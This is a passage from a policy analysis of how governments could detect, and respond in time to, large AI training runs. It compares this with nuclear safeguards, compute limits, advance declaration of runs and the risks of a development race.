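A late intervention can achieve less than a positive margin suggests. If the rival stops on day 60, it still has a checkpoint with two-thirds of the planned training completed and can resume from there. Larger clusters also leave less time to react. The 400,000-chip run in the worked example lasts 22.5 days, so an agreement that takes 30 days to invoke would take effect 7.5 days after the run ended.

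Governments can shorten some of these times by preparing. IFP wants the US government to set risk thresholds in advance, with a planned response when one is reached. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter arrangement in which every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, where the operator can cut the power from a single point. A run could then be stopped as soon as the decision was made.

### Timely warning in nuclear safeguards

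Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programs to weapons. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state has prepared everything else. It then sets goals for how quickly inspections should detect a diversion:

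| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous material, the target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time a state needs to turn the material into bomb parts. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. An American law of 1978 therefore made "timely warning" a test for letting other countries reprocess nuclear fuel supplied by the United States. Timely warning means that Washington would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a bomb.

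In a 1961 essay, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the prospect of detection deters a violator only if the violator also expects the reaction to outweigh the gain from the violation. More frequent inspections do not help if governments spend the available weeks disputing the evidence or are unwilling to act on it.

Another way to gain time is to slow the rival down. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. According to the governments that negotiated the agreement, these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

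A limit on chips could do the same for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, and on clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% utilization, the time needed to reach the training limit depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

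| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 16 | 5 years |

A training run on a large cluster would reach the limit before any diplomatic response could stop it, so the proposal depends on monitoring those clusters beforehand. A group that kept to 16 chips would need years to reach it, unless it combined many clusters of that size.

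### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for the industrial side of AI. In both fields, observers look for a large, visible step because the final product is easy to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, so monitoring has long focused on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. The United Nations document on verification similarly argues for monitoring computing power, because frontier training needs large amounts of it and it is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

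The supply chains are also narrow enough to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

A country with a large civilian data center is in a similar position to one with a civilian enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog call it "hedging" when a country builds up the ability to make a weapon but puts off the decision to make one. An observer can learn about a country's ability from evidence of a data center, but not whether the country has decided to use it.

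The nuclear comparison is much weaker for the product. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for a bomb, but there is no agreed amount of computing that makes a model dangerous. The amount needed for any given ability also falls as algorithms improve. If better algorithms triple what a chip can achieve each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a result that takes 90 days today would take the same cluster 10 days two years from now. A model is also harder to seize than plutonium, because a developer can copy its weights to another country before inspectors reach the data center.

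The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, objects more broadly that arms control's method of counting and capping weapons doesn't fit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology. That is a serious problem for an agreement to limit AI, but less so for one that only gives warning of large training runs, since it would not need to count a country's AI systems.

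Institutions can also be slow to react. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Nuclear monitoring tended to improve after failures. For example, the IAEA gained wider inspection powers only after the 1991 discovery of a large secret nuclear program in Iraq that it had mostly missed.

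### Declaring runs in advance

Rivals could avoid much of the detection problem by telling each other about large runs before they start. In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026), Daley examines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it. The agreement would permit these declared runs but prohibit undeclared ones of that size.

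AI laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if something didn't match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious violation and what the consequences would be.

Daley doesn't propose a notice period, but its length matters a great deal. A 60-day inspection could just finish before the run began if notice came 60 days ahead, but with 14 days' notice it would finish 46 days into a 90-day run.

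Declarations would also make other evidence easier to interpret. Large training jobs are legal at present, so detecting one does not indicate a violation. Under the agreement, detecting a job that was not on the list would point to a violation, and a declared run would explain a sudden rise in a site's activity.

The bargain depends on both sides preferring warning to secrecy. Daley thinks this is plausible if both expect AI development to continue, neither believes a small lead would give it a lasting monopoly, and the burden of emergency efforts to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to take part, because warning would help its rival catch up.

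Espionage is a further obstacle, because records that show a run is within the rules may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will share less. The other side will then be less sure that the government is complying and will ask for more access. Better analysis may not help, because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

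Politics then determines how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed directly from the science. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that each side can see exactly what information leaves its data centers, and having scientists from both countries test the methods before negotiating positions become fixed. A comparable group of scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. AI verification is at an early stage, and IFP says that, even by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on its technical side. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement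 made today would probably need large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns.

Even with declarations, monitors need to detect runs promptly, because a country that cheats will not declare its run. Daley writes that if monitors discover the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning." He therefore wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections or a temporary loss of market access.

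### Threats and hidden projects

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of an agreement. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. The threat has to come early enough that there is still a training run to disable. If coercion takes 45 days, detecting a 90-day run on its first day leaves enough time, but detecting it on day 60 leaves only 30 days.

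Critics of this approach doubt that states could agree on which projects are dangerous enough to attack, and fear that an attack could start a war. The timing evidence adds to these doubts, because outsiders are most likely to see a large data center while it is under construction. A state that waits for clear evidence of a dangerous run may act too late, and one that acts earlier may attack an ordinary business.

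An early attack can also drive a program into hiding. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq then expanded its secret work on enriching uranium, part of a program that inspectors largely missed until 1991.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, considers an AI project that is hidden from the start. In the scenario, the United States and China put almost all their AI chips in data centers that both can audit. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

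That decade is the time needed to overtake everyone else, not the length of a training run. One version of the scenario gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide in early 2029. At 40% utilization, that many chips could repeat the 3.1 × 10²⁶-operation run from the worked example in 18 days. Each of the project's runs might finish before anyone noticed, but it would still fall behind because its rivals would have hundreds of times as many chips.

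The estimate therefore depends on its assumptions about chips and algorithms. A breakthrough that let a small cluster match a large one would undermine it, and Alexander acknowledges that an agreement of this kind stops working once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites is the first enforcement task to become impossible.

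The two countries would also have to set up the monitoring in time. Alexander expects the technology for auditing the data centers to take one to two years to prepare. If work on it began only when a 90-day run started, it would not be ready until at least 275 days after the run ended.

### Promises that depend on a lead

Some companies' safety commitments depend on how close their competitors are. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

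A lead is hard to measure from public information. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and a rival releases an equally capable one on 30 June, so the lead looks like 180 days. If the rival finished its model 30 days before releasing it, the real lead was 150 days. If the rival kept the finished model secret for 210 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the rival was actually 30 days ahead.

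The same problem affects estimates for whole countries. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They cite rankings by Artificial Analysis, which tests publicly available models, so the real gap could be shorter if Chinese companies are holding back better ones.

To decide on a pause, a company needs to know what its rivals will have when the pause ends. If pretraining takes 90 days and the company knows that no rival has begun a comparable run, it can pause for up to 90 days before any rival finishes one. If a rival started 50 days ago, the company has only 40 days. Evidence that places the start somewhere in the past quarter can't distinguish these cases.

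A condition tied to a public event is easier to check than one tied to who is ahead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can observe a release, but it comes too late to show who was ahead during training. If two companies will each stop only when they have a lead, and each overestimates the other's progress, both will keep going even though either might have been willing to stop.

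### Whether early warning speeds up a race

Knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*. A higher *μ* makes capability matter more to winning, relative to lowering safety.

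Take the simplest case, with two teams that care only about winning safely themselves. If both capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead. A team that is ahead by 0.1 chooses *s* = 0.1, because with any more the other team could win by cutting its own safety. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/2. If neither knows even that, both choose *μ*/2. The average risk of disaster is then:

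| What each team knows | Risk if *μ* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Most of the increase comes from teams learning about themselves, which real developers can hardly avoid. Learning about the rival as well adds nothing when *μ* is 1 and about 8 percentage points when it is 2. Knowing the size of its lead makes the leader safer if the lead is large but reckless if it is narrow. The model leaves out negotiation and agreements, so it can't capture the main benefit that Daley expects from warning.

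An experiment with human players gives some support to the concern about close races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90% depending on the group.

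In the fullest statistical model, which covered 338 people, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was less robust. The researchers had not registered either effect as a hypothesis in advance, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered. Every player could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment does not show whether hiding them would have made the race safer.

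Secrecy is also dangerous because a government that can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. After satellites photographed the country, a September 1961 intelligence estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Even with this lower estimate, the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

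Uncertainty about what a rival's model can do can also encourage theft. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Advance notice of a training run would not remove that motive, because it would not reveal how capable the model was.

Early warning can also change what the rival does. Allison and Herzog argue that a sudden improvement in detection could make a state with a secret nuclear program pause, abandon or rush to finish it. Similarly, if an AI developer learned that a foreign government had noticed its training run, it could move the weights elsewhere or add chips to finish sooner.

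False alarms also cause harm. If a company takes 100,000 GPUs away from other work for 30 days to respond to a rival's run that doesn't exist, it loses about $180 million of computing at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A state that acts on a false alarm could damage an agreement by accusing a rival, or start a conflict by attacking it.

Hidden runs are probably rare, so even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a government checks 20 sites once a month, making 240 checks a year, and a hidden run is under way during 2 of them. A method that catches 90% of hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other checks would raise about 14 alarms, and only about 2 would be real.

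If the government requires a second, independent detection a month later, and both hidden runs are still going then, it can expect about 2.2 confirmed alarms a year, of which 1.6 are real. The extra month makes the evidence much more reliable, but if a 90-day run is first detected on the day it starts, a 60-day inspection would finish just as the run ends instead of 30 days before.
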